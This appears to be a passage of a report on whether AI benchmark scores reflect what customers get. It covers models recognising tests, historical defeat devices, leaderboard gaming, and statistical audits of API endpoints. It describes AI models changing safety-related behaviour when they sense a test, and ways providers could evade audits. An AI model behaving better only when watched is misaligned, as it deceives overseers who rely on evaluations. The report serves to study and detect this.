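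Models' internal signals provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers found signals linked to test awareness, strengthened or removed them, and saw safety-related behaviour change. Anthropic looked for such signals in its audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't report the direction or size of the effect on those choices. The objection is fair, because without the direction a reader can't tell whether to adjust the published results up or down.

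Nearly all of this evidence concerns conduct, such as honesty or caution, and it probably applies only weakly to a science benchmark like GPQA-Diamond. A model that suspects a safety test can choose to behave better, but recognising a chemistry test doesn't give it more knowledge of chemistry. It could reason for longer or, if it has the tools, search for the answer, as has happened on BrowseComp. On a closed-book science question, it has much less room to improve. None of these experiments found that recognising a test raised a model's score on an ordinary knowledge test.

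### A learned habit or a provider's rule?

Suppose an outside evaluator sends 500 chemistry questions in exam format and the same 500 rewritten as emails from a laboratory, and the model gets 85% of the first set right and 79% of the second. The evaluator can't tell from these scores alone why they differ. The provider might be sending anything that looks like an exam to a better model, the model might have learned to work harder on exams, or the exam format might just be easier because it offers four answers to choose from, which the emails don't.

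Longer answers and slower replies on the exam set would be equally consistent with a provider that allots more reasoning time to recognised tests and with a model that adjusts the length of its own reasoning. More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

With an open model, the evaluator can check whether the provider's service causes the gap by downloading the weights and running both sets on its own computers. If the gap is still six points, no provider's rule is needed to explain it. If the gap disappears there but persists at the provider's endpoint, a rule or a fault in the provider's service is responsible. For closed models, only the provider can run this check. An outsider who finds a gap in a closed model can say that the score doesn't carry over to customers' requests, which is what a buyer most needs to know, but shouldn't accuse the company of cheating on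 that evidence alone.

### Which defences still work

Anonymous accounts can hide an evaluator from the provider, but they don't stop the model from recognising a test. The model receives the prompt, not the billing details, and an exam-style question looks the same whichever account sends it.

New questions help a lot against memorised and searchable answers. They also make the benchmark harder for a model to name, but it can still sense a test if the questions keep the old style. For tests that allow web access, evaluators can block pages that contain the answers, as Anthropic did before its re-run, and read the logs for any the block missed. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that developers also remove descriptions of specific evaluations from training data. Cam admits that the case for this so far rests heavily on intuition. Removing the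 descriptions might stop a model from recognising a benchmark by name, though no developer could filter out every exam on the internet.

Realistic tasks make a test harder for both the provider's software and the model to recognise, because they remove clues that both could use. They are only a partial remedy, though. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, and GDPval, which uses tasks from real jobs. The model almost never said that the motive behind the request was to measure performance, but when asked where the transcript came from, it usually said a test.

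## Documented cases in which the tested version differed from the public one

Makers of cars, graphics cards and phones have sold products that detected a test and behaved differently while it ran. Outsiders could prove this because they could buy the products and test them again under other conditions. There is less documented evidence for AI. In the best-known AI case, a company gave a public leaderboard a different version of its model from the one it released, so the model didn't need to detect the test.

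### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the US and Europe, regulators measure a new car's exhaust on a fixture that holds the car still while its wheels turn at a fixed pattern of speeds. One American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that regulators publish these conditions so that independent parties can repeat the test, but that this also lets a manufacturer program its cars to recognize it. Publishing an AI benchmark likewise lets outsiders repeat the test and lets a provider program its system to recognize it.

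Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to turn their emission controls fully on only when software detected an official emissions test. The software checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving, the cars reduced these controls and emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles in the US.

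According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen gained from this because its soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles if the controls had run in normal use. The company had to guarantee the filter for 120,000 miles.

Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from two Volkswagen diesels on the road. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The measurements didn't show why emissions were so high. Regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In January 2017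 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

Contag and colleagues later found the mechanism in the engine software's code. They identified a potential defeat device, the US legal term for such software, in 406 of the 926 versions they examined. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. The Fiat finding rests on the researchers' own analysis, whereas Volkswagen confessed.

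Volkswagen, one of the world's largest carmakers, sold cars rigged to pass emissions tests for about six years before it was caught, despite the risk of leaks and a ruined reputation. So if nobody has exposed a particular AI company, that is only weak evidence that it gives testers and the public the same model.

### Graphics drivers that recognised benchmarks

In 2001, many reviewers timed new graphics cards with the game Quake III. The hardware site HardOCP suspected that ATI's driver, the software through which a computer uses its graphics card, gave this game special treatment. HardOCP changed every "Quake" in the program file to "Quack" and ran it again on the same machine. The game was around 15% slower, according to Neowin's *ATI drivers geared for Quake 3*. The driver had been lowering the quality of the game's surface textures to gain speed. ATI removed this hidden setting after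 harsh criticism, according to Weinand's *RADEON 8500*.

The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that balancing speed against image quality is an ordinary part of designing a graphics card. This defence has some merit, because people who bought the card to play Quake III got the same driver as the reviewers, so the score was accurate for that game. But the score misled people who used it to judge how fast other games would run, or who assumed that the picture quality was unchanged.

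NVIDIA couldn't use that defence two years later, because the program its driver recognised, 3DMark03, was purely a benchmark. The *Audit Report* (2003) by Futuremark, which made 3DMark03, identified detection mechanisms in certain NVIDIA drivers. Futuremark disabled the detection by making trivial changes to the benchmark's code that didn't alter the workload. Some NVIDIA products then scored up to 24.1% lower, while competitors' products stayed within the 3% margin of error, according to the passage quoted in HotHardware's *ATI 256MB Radeon 9800 Pro Vs GeForce Fx 5900 Ultra*. If the changes had made the benchmark harder, the competitors' scores should have dropped too.

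The 24.1% figure slightly overstates the drop. *Nvidia cries foul as hand caught in cookie jar* gives the two scores as 5,806 and 4,679, which is a drop of 19.4%. The 24.1% is how much higher the first score is than the second.

Futuremark's first report had "cheating" in its title. In June 2003, Futuremark and Nvidia issued a joint statement in which Futuremark called the driver design an application-specific optimisation, not a cheat. The companies had disagreed about what to call the design, and the statement didn't change the gap Futuremark had measured.

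Futuremark released a patch that blocked the detection, but NVIDIA's next driver got around it. Tom's Hardware reported that the optimisations were active again, and the score of the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra rose from 4,729 to 5,715, or 21%. An older card, the GeForce 4 Ti 4800, gained only 2% from the same driver. Evaluators who block one way of recognising a test therefore have to keep checking for new ones.

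### Phones that recognised benchmark apps by name

Every Android app has a package name, which the phone's software can read when the app starts. In 2013 Ars Technica discovered that Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 used these names to recognise popular benchmarks and switch to a faster mode. The site made a copy of Geekbench 3 called "Stealthbench", changing only the package name, according to the article text carried by MacSurfer. Both apps did the same work, so any difference between their scores had to come from the phone.

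Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, found that eight of the 13 devices they listed raised their processor speed when they recognised at least one benchmark. Apart from Apple and Motorola, every manufacturer they had worked with had shipped at least one such device. The gains were small, and Shimpi and Klug thought they were hardly worth the bad press. On the Note 3, one graphics test ran 3.3% faster on screen and 10% faster off screen than a renamed copy that the phone did not recognise. They also noticed that manufacturers had to keep updating their lists of benchmark names, and that the lists differed between devices.

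Geekbench's makers built a detector for score boosting into their app and analysed thousands of reports from users' phones and tablets. They then named ten Samsung and Sony devices that boosted their scores and removed those devices from the Geekbench chart (Geekbench, *Combatting Benchmark Boosting*, 2014).

Five years after the first scandal, Huawei did the same thing on a much larger scale. In *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, Frumusanu and Cutress (2018) tested an Honor Play, a phone from Huawei's sub-brand, with a public graphics benchmark and with a special edition of it that the phone didn't recognise. The phone drew 66.54 frames per second on the special edition and 127.36 on the public one, which is 91% more. It also used almost twice as much power on the public one.

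UL (2018), which had bought Futuremark, then ran its own comparison. It tested each phone with the version of 3DMark in Google's app store and with a private version that neither the public nor manufacturers could get. The two versions ran identical tests, but scores on the public one were up to 47% higher. UL concluded that the phones were responding to the app's name rather than to the kind of work it did. It removed the scores of three models based on its own tests, and those of a fourth based on tests by Frumusanu and Cutress.

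Huawei acknowledged that its software recognises benchmarking apps and "intelligently adapts" to a performance mode, according to Android Authority (2018). It promised to let users switch this mode on themselves, which UL's rules allow as long as the mode is off by default. A Huawei executive told Frumusanu and Cutress that rivals published unrealistic scores and that Huawei could not stay silent.

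The gains were much bigger in 2018 because Huawei had made ordinary use slower. Frumusanu (2018), in *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks*, explains that Huawei limited the new phones to about 4–4.5 watts in demanding 3D work but exempted a list of benchmarks. On the Note 3, ordinary apps could reach the same speed as benchmarks, but benchmarks reached it a little sooner.

Some phone makers still treat known benchmarks differently. In April 2026, UL found that two RedMagic phones scored up to 24% higher on the public 3DMark app than on a renamed private version (UL Solutions, *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones*, 2026). The phones' maker argued that users should decide how to balance power and heat. Android Authority replied that the phones clearly used different profiles when they recognised specific apps, and UL found no way for users to turn off the faster mode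 while 3DMark was running.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. Meta said in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Users soon noticed that the Arena version gave longer, chattier answers full of emojis.

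The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the company had customised this version to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of its contests so that people could judge for themselves, and promised to update their rules. They also added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the Llama 4 models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His statement goes further than what Meta and the Arena had both acknowledged, that the version on the leaderboard wasn't the one people could download.

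Meta supplied a separate Maverick model for the Arena, so its systems didn't have to pick out the Arena's prompts from ordinary traffic. This makes the case closer to the problem of private endpoints before a release, and not an example of benchmark recognition. People discovered the mismatch within days, partly because Maverick's weights were public and anyone could run the released model and compare. If Meta had offered Maverick only as a closed service, users could still have noticed a change in style, but would have had much more trouble showing that it came from a different model.

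### The Leaderboard Illusion

The Maverick affair raised the question of how many other versions companies had tested on the Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclosed this.

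"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that some providers could test many unreleased variants at once, under false names, and publish only the best one's score. In a sample of contests collected between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. It found none from academic laboratories. The paper couldn't determine how much any company gained, because the private variants' scores weren't available.

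To estimate the gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in internal tests. Those versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Chance alone could easily produce a gap like the first one, which was 17 points. The scores of the two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average.

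### What the best of 27 adds

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variant's true skill plus an independent, normally distributed random error.

The chance that a single error is below $z$ standard errors is $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all 27 are below $z$ is therefore

$$\Phi(z)^{27}$$

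Setting this equal to one half gives $\Phi(z) = 0.5^{1/27} \approx 0.975$, so the median of the largest error is $z \approx 1.95$. This means there is a 50% chance that the best of the 27 scores is at least 1.95 standard errors too high. The average is slightly higher, at about 2.0, because the largest error is occasionally much bigger.

With a standard error of 11 points, the company would gain about 22 points on average without improving its model. A 22-point lead over an equally good rival implies that the model would win 53% of their contests, when the true rate is 50%. This small difference can move the model up several places at the crowded top of a leaderboard.

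Real variants also differ in quality, so the highest scorer will usually be a better model as well as a luckier one. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Their summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants, which is hard to reconcile with this result. For 20 variants to produce a 50-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with 11 points from chance alone in the example above.

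If the company releases the winning variant, its customers get whatever part of the gain is real, and the part due to luck fades from the model's score as it collects new votes. If the company releases a different version, as Meta did with Maverick, customers may get none of the gain.

### Who got the Arena's data

The Arena also gave some companies much more data than others. A provider sees the prompts sent to its models, so it learns more when the Arena shows those models more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while a model from Reka, a small startup, took part in at most 3.3%.

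This data can help a company prepare because Arena users repeat prompts. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues tested how much the data could help. They trained three copies of a small model identically except for the share of Arena data in the training mix, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with another AI model as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. The paper's headline figure of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. It doesn't mean that the model became twice as capable, since the copy with the most Arena data only roughly matched Llama 3.1 8B.

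On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the same three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. The MMLU results support this only modestly, because practice at answering chat prompts wouldn't be expected to teach a model much history or law. Fresh chat prompts from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better check. The experiment shows that a company could improve its results a lot by training on Arena data, but not that any company did so.

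The Arena's operators disputed the paper, and one of the site's founders said it was full of inaccuracies. They said their public policy had described pre-release testing since March 2024, and that a provider that chose to submit fewer models had not been treated unfairly. Singh and colleagues had asked them to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of private variants per provider, such as to three at a time. The operators rejected the first request because outsiders can't check scores for models that nobody else can use. That is a reasonable objection to ranking unreleased models, but the Arena could still state how many variants a company had tried before it picked the winner, so that readers could do the calculation above themselves. The operators were more open to changing how often each model appears, and said they would write a new sampling method.

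### What proof would look like for an AI service

Neither the Maverick case nor the private variants show a provider recognising a panel's prompts on a public endpoint and handling them differently. Hosts of open-weight models sometimes run altered versions without saying so, but that alone isn't benchmark recognition.

UL's method for phones is harder to apply to AI models. UL could rename a phone app without changing the work it does, but a test question's wording is both what a provider could recognise and the task the model has to do. If a score falls after an evaluator rewords the questions, the provider may have stopped recognising them, but the new wording may also be harder, or the model may have memorised the old one.

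Using competitors as a control group, as Futuremark did, would help with the first of these doubts. An evaluator could send the reworded questions to many providers, and if only one provider's score fell sharply, the new wording probably wouldn't be the cause. But the model might still have memorised the original questions, and the evaluator couldn't read the provider's code to settle the matter. Contag and colleagues could study Volkswagen's engine software because every car carried a copy of it. The software that routes requests to an AI model stays on the provider's computers, so outsiders would probably need a leak, a court order or a confession to learn what it does.

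## Checking whether testers and customers get the same model

Outsiders can't read the software that routes requests to an AI model, but an evaluator can send the same questions twice, once under its own name and once from an account that the provider can't link to it. If the two scores differ by more than chance allows, the provider may be treating the evaluator differently from other customers.

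### The anonymous account

Artificial Analysis calls this mystery shopping, and does it largely because the model behind a private endpoint may differ from the one customers later get. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that his company is open about this policy with every lab it works with. The labs know to expect checks but don't know which account they will come from.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the company currently runs its speed tests through a mix of anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and keys that providers supply for benchmarking. Whenever its main account with a provider isn't anonymous, it registers a separate anonymous account and uses it as an ordinary developer would. It sends identical requests from both accounts to the same endpoint. If the results differ materially, it investigates before drawing conclusions.

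The same document sets out terms that providers accept when they submit an endpoint. They may not identify Artificial Analysis's traffic by account, key, IP address, request headers, content or traffic patterns and serve it differently. They also may not give it reserved hardware, a different level of compression, or smaller batches (groups of requests processed together), which would make each reply faster. If Artificial Analysis reasonably suspects a breach, it can publish the anonymous account's results instead, remove the provider from its rankings, or say publicly what happened. The terms don't detect breaches by themselves, but a provider that broke them would find it hard to call its conduct an ordinary optimisation, as happened at the end of the dispute over 3DMark03.

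Comparing a known evaluator's account with an anonymous one won't reveal special treatment if the provider recognizes the questions. A provider that looks for the wording of GPQA-Diamond will give both accounts the better model, both will score 85%, and the evaluator will see no problem. Even if the questions are secret, the provider can detect the test when both accounts send identical requests. Identical requests make the results easier to compare, but a provider that keeps a hash of every prompt will notice that an unknown customer has sent the same unusual text as a well-known evaluator.

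### Two accounts and two kinds of question

An evaluator can learn more by varying the questions as well as the account. It runs a panel of known questions and a set of unseen questions of similar difficulty, using both its own account and an anonymous one for each, which gives four scores. The table shows the scores that several hypothetical kinds of behaviour would produce. In every case, customers with new tasks get correct answers 75% of the time, and special treatment or memorised answers raise the rate to 85%.

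| What is going on | Own account, known items | Anonymous, known items | Own account, unseen items | Anonymous, unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| The provider recognises the account | 85 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| The provider recognises the wording | 85 | 85 | 75 | 75 |
| The model has memorised answers | 85 | 85 | 75 | 75 |
| The provider acts only if it recognises both account and wording | 85 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
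| The provider acts if it recognises either | 85 | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| The provider has linked the anonymous account to the evaluator | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The most informative result is a gap in scores between accounts given the same questions. Memorised answers can't explain the gap, because the model has memorised them for every account. The model detecting a test can't explain it either, because the model normally receives the prompt but not the customer's name. The remaining explanations are the provider's systems or an ordinary difference between the accounts, such as a different service tier.

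An evaluator learns much less from a gap between scores on known and unseen questions. Recognised wording, memorised answers and harder unseen questions would all produce the same four numbers.

The four scores can also show whether the account matters more for one kind of question. Write $s$ for a score, with $O$ and $A$ for the evaluator's own and the anonymous account, and $K$ and $U$ for known and unseen items:

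$$D = (s_{OK} - s_{AK}) - (s_{OU} - s_{AU})$$

If the provider acts only when it recognises both the account and the wording, $D$ is (85 − 75) − (75 − 75) = 10 points. If it looks only at the account, $D$ is zero, although both account gaps are 10 points. Memorised answers and differences in difficulty affect both accounts equally, so they cancel out, at least roughly. A clearly positive $D$ would therefore be strong evidence that the provider recognises the benchmark.

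The design fails if the provider has linked the two accounts, because all four scores are then 85 while real customers get a model that scores 75. It also fails if the provider recognises exam-style questions and gives the unseen ones special treatment too, so the unseen questions have to look like ordinary work. The evaluator should also send them from both accounts at about the same time, because the provider may have a copy after the first use.

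### How many questions it takes

A small gap is hard to tell from luck. Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and ask for an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists. If each account gets its own questions and accuracy is near $p$, the number of questions needed per account to find a gap of $d$ is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $p = 0.75$ and $d = 0.03$, this gives 7.85 × 0.375 / 0.0009, or about 3,300 questions per account. Detecting a 10-point gap takes only about 300. One pass through GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more.

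Pairing the questions helps a lot. If both accounts answer the same questions, most of the luck in which questions came up affects them equally, and only the questions that exactly one account gets right carry information. If $\psi$ is the share of such questions, then

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\psi}{d^2}$$

If the two sets of answers are independent, $\psi$ is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, and the formula again gives 3,300 questions. If $\psi$ is 0.10, the evaluator needs only about 870 questions to find a 3-point gap. On average, the more accurate account would be right and the other wrong on 57 of those questions, and the reverse would be true on 30.

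A value near 0.10 is plausible for some panels. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, sent each question to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant three times. Without web search, two runs through the same endpoint gave different answers 8.9% of the time on BBQ, a test of social bias, and 4.3% of the time on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. Answers would probably vary more on questions that are harder for the model, so the saving would be smaller.

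An evaluator can pair results across accounts by sending both the same question, but can't pair known questions with unseen ones because they are different questions. With paired accounts and $\psi = 0.10$, measuring $D$ to within the same 3 points takes about 1,740 known and 1,740 unseen questions. Writing that many good new questions is expensive. Pairing also means sending each secret question twice, which may reveal the anonymous account. To avoid this, an evaluator can divide the secret questions at random between the accounts, which requires a larger sample, or write two versions of each question with different numbers.

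Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who runs a fresh test each month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). Checking results as they come in and stopping at the first significant one also produces too many false alarms. *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) presents a method that stays valid however often the evaluator checks, and applies it to a partly simulated audit of model routing that used real replies.

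Some changes are too small to detect with a benchmark. Cai and colleagues found that compressing the large Llama 3 lowered its MMLU score by only 0.4 points. To detect that gap without pairing results by question, an evaluator would need about 170,000 questions per account. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare the models' replies without grading them.

### Comparing the replies

A language model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so even the same model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. But the probabilities are characteristic of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model.

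Their test works as follows. The auditor picks about 25 prompts, such as the opening of a Wikipedia paragraph that the model has to continue. It collects about ten replies to each prompt from the provider's endpoint, and as many from a trusted copy of the model. It then lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Call this count $k$. The distance between the two piles, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

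$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the provider, $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the trusted copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all such pairs. If replies match at 11 positions on average, whichever pile they come from, the distance is 11 + 11 − 22 = 0. If replies from different piles match at only 8 positions, it is 11 + 11 − 16 = 6.

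Some distance will appear by chance. To find out how much, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two random groups, measure the distance again and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

With ten replies per prompt, the test detected a typical change, such as compression or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It always detected a swap for a different model, except when both were Llama models, when it did so about three-quarters of the time.

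Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. To allow for a common, mild form of compression, the researchers failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

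These failures show that the endpoints behaved differently from Meta's published weights, but they don't show that the providers cheated or that customers got worse answers. Perplexity's replies, for example, were less varied than they should have been, which a lower temperature setting would explain. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.39). The audit also didn't test for benchmark recognition, since it never compared how an endpoint treated test questions with how it treated ordinary ones.

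Asking for ten replies to the same odd prompt could also alert a provider. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test to avoid this. The auditor sends the provider 100 prompts from real conversations, each only once, and runs each prompt 100 times on its own copy of the model. To score every reply, the auditor finds each word's rank in the copy's list of likely next words and averages the logarithms of those ranks.

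The auditor then ranks the provider's reply among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the provider's reply is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. If they bunch together, the provider is running something else.

Zhu and colleagues measured the test's detection rate on mixed traffic by varying the share of replies from a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaging the results over the whole range. The test's average was 39% to 64% for copies of three small models compressed to 4 bits per weight, compared with 21% to 63% for the older test. Its average was 86% to 90% when the provider had secretly added instructions that make a model ignore its safety rules.

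A third approach uses log probabilities, which reveal more about a model than the text of its reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request one token of output repeatedly and average its log probabilities. Their method can detect a single step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many providers don't return log probabilities, and a provider that recognises an audit could send the real model's log probabilities.

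### Where these tests fail

Cai and colleagues tried several tests against the tricks a dishonest provider might use. One test trained a classifier to recognise a model by its writing style. Earlier research had found that such classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 replies from each version of four models, but it distinguished the originals from compressed copies with an accuracy of only 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

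Asking the model to identify itself works even worse. Direct questions usually produced the correct family name and developer, but fewer than 5% of those about size or compression produced a reliable answer. A provider can also fake the family name with one line of hidden instructions, such as "You are LLaMA".

Model equality testing held up only slightly better. For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found that it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, and often no more than the 5% expected from false alarms. It did better on a larger model, but when they mixed the traffic so that only 20% of the replies came from the compressed copy, it did no better than chance. Zhu and colleagues found that neither their own test nor the older one could reliably detect 8-bit copies. The 77.4% figure is therefore too optimistic for mild compression.

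Failing to detect an 8-bit copy usually does little harm to someone who only wants to know whether a benchmark score is accurate, because the copy scores nearly the same. Mixed traffic can matter much more. If a provider sent 20% of customers' requests to the small Llama 3, which scored 15.4 points lower on MMLU than the large one, the average score customers get would drop by about three points. But a model that much weaker is also easier to detect than a compressed copy, so the 20% result doesn't show that such a provider would go undetected.

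The most serious weakness of all these tests is that they only work if the provider handles the auditor's prompts the way it handles everyone else's. If the provider keeps a list of prompts that auditors use and answers those with the real model, it will pass on every listed prompt, however many replies the auditor collects. Ordinary-looking prompts reduce this risk, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how the test works.

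### Two auditors from 2026

Two newer methods detect mixed traffic better and don't need a copy of the weights. They compare a reseller's endpoint with a trusted one, such as the developer's own.

IRIS, an audit method from Zhang and colleagues, prompts a model for random numbers or random strings of digits, which language models are bad at producing. One model might produce 7 too often, and another might rarely repeat a digit. A classifier learns these patterns from the outputs of a trusted endpoint and of likely substitutes. A small pilot estimates how many requests the real audit will need.

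Some replies are giveaways, because the genuine model would hardly ever produce them. If a substitute answers a share $\varepsilon$ of requests and a share $q$ of its replies are giveaways, the chance of seeing at least one in $m$ requests is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon q)^m$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$, 19 requests give a 95% chance of finding the substitute. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the same $q$, 119 are needed. The number of requests grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. If the genuine model often produces the same replies, the number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead, so finding a substitute that handles a tenth of the traffic takes about a hundred times as many requests as finding one that handles all of it.

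The researchers tried 272 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, drawn from 17 models on OpenRouter. They set aside 54 pairings as too similar to separate, often because the models belonged to the same family. In the other 218, the substitute answered 30% of the requests, and IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time with 80 requests. It raised a false alarm in 1.7% of tests. The 85% excludes the 54 similar pairings, even though a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious choice for a dishonest reseller.

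*KBF* instead uses questions about obscure numerical facts. It looks for questions that a particular model keeps answering the same way, often wrongly, while other models answer differently. Famous facts are unsuitable because every model gets them right, and the most obscure are unsuitable because no model answers consistently. The auditor finds suitable questions using the trusted endpoint, repeats them there to measure how often the model's answers change, and then sends them to the suspect endpoint.

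For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the auditor had 224 such questions, and the model contradicted itself on 1.3% of them. To be cautious, the auditor assumes the highest rate consistent with this result at 99% confidence, about 4.5%. An honest reseller should then average at most about 10 differing answers. One reseller's answers differed 13.4% of the time, which would be 30 of the 224. The chance of an honest reseller giving that many is less than one in a million. Another reseller's rate was 5.4%, or 12 answers, which could easily be chance.

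In tests on 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and produced no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. In simulations of mixed traffic, it reached a 95% detection rate once a cheap substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of the same class, the share had to be 22% to 55%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

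The researchers also checked 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and flagged seven of them, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. A separate comparison covered seven platforms that each sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The method flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. This pattern fits deliberate substitution, though *KBF* treats a flag as a reason to investigate, not proof.

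False alarms matter more than missed cases when an accusation could ruin a company. KBF's researchers gave five models ordinary business settings, such as a customer-service role or a higher temperature, and ran several auditing methods on them. In 30 honest comparisons, KBF raised no false alarms, IRIS raised 6 and model equality testing raised 29. Model equality testing checks only whether two sets of replies differ, so it should react when someone changes the instructions, and the 29 alarms don't show that it is broken. Researchers also tend to find their own new method best under conditions they chose, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

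Both methods still depend on the provider not recognising the probes. Few customers ask for sixteen random digits 80 times in a row, so a provider could recognise that probe. KBF's questions look more natural, and the auditor can write new ones at any time. But its researchers say it offers no security against a provider that recognises every probe.

### Innocent reasons for a difference

An honest provider's replies can vary for several reasons, including rounding. Computers round intermediate results, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and this changes the rest of the reply. Good tests allow for this variation. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics chip, their test reported a difference in 6%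 to 9% of trials, close to the 5% that chance alone would produce.

Differences between hosting companies are larger. Zhang and colleagues compared providers that offered the same open model, and IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and variation in the software that does the calculations. If nearly every pair of hosts differs, a difference alone is poor evidence of misconduct.

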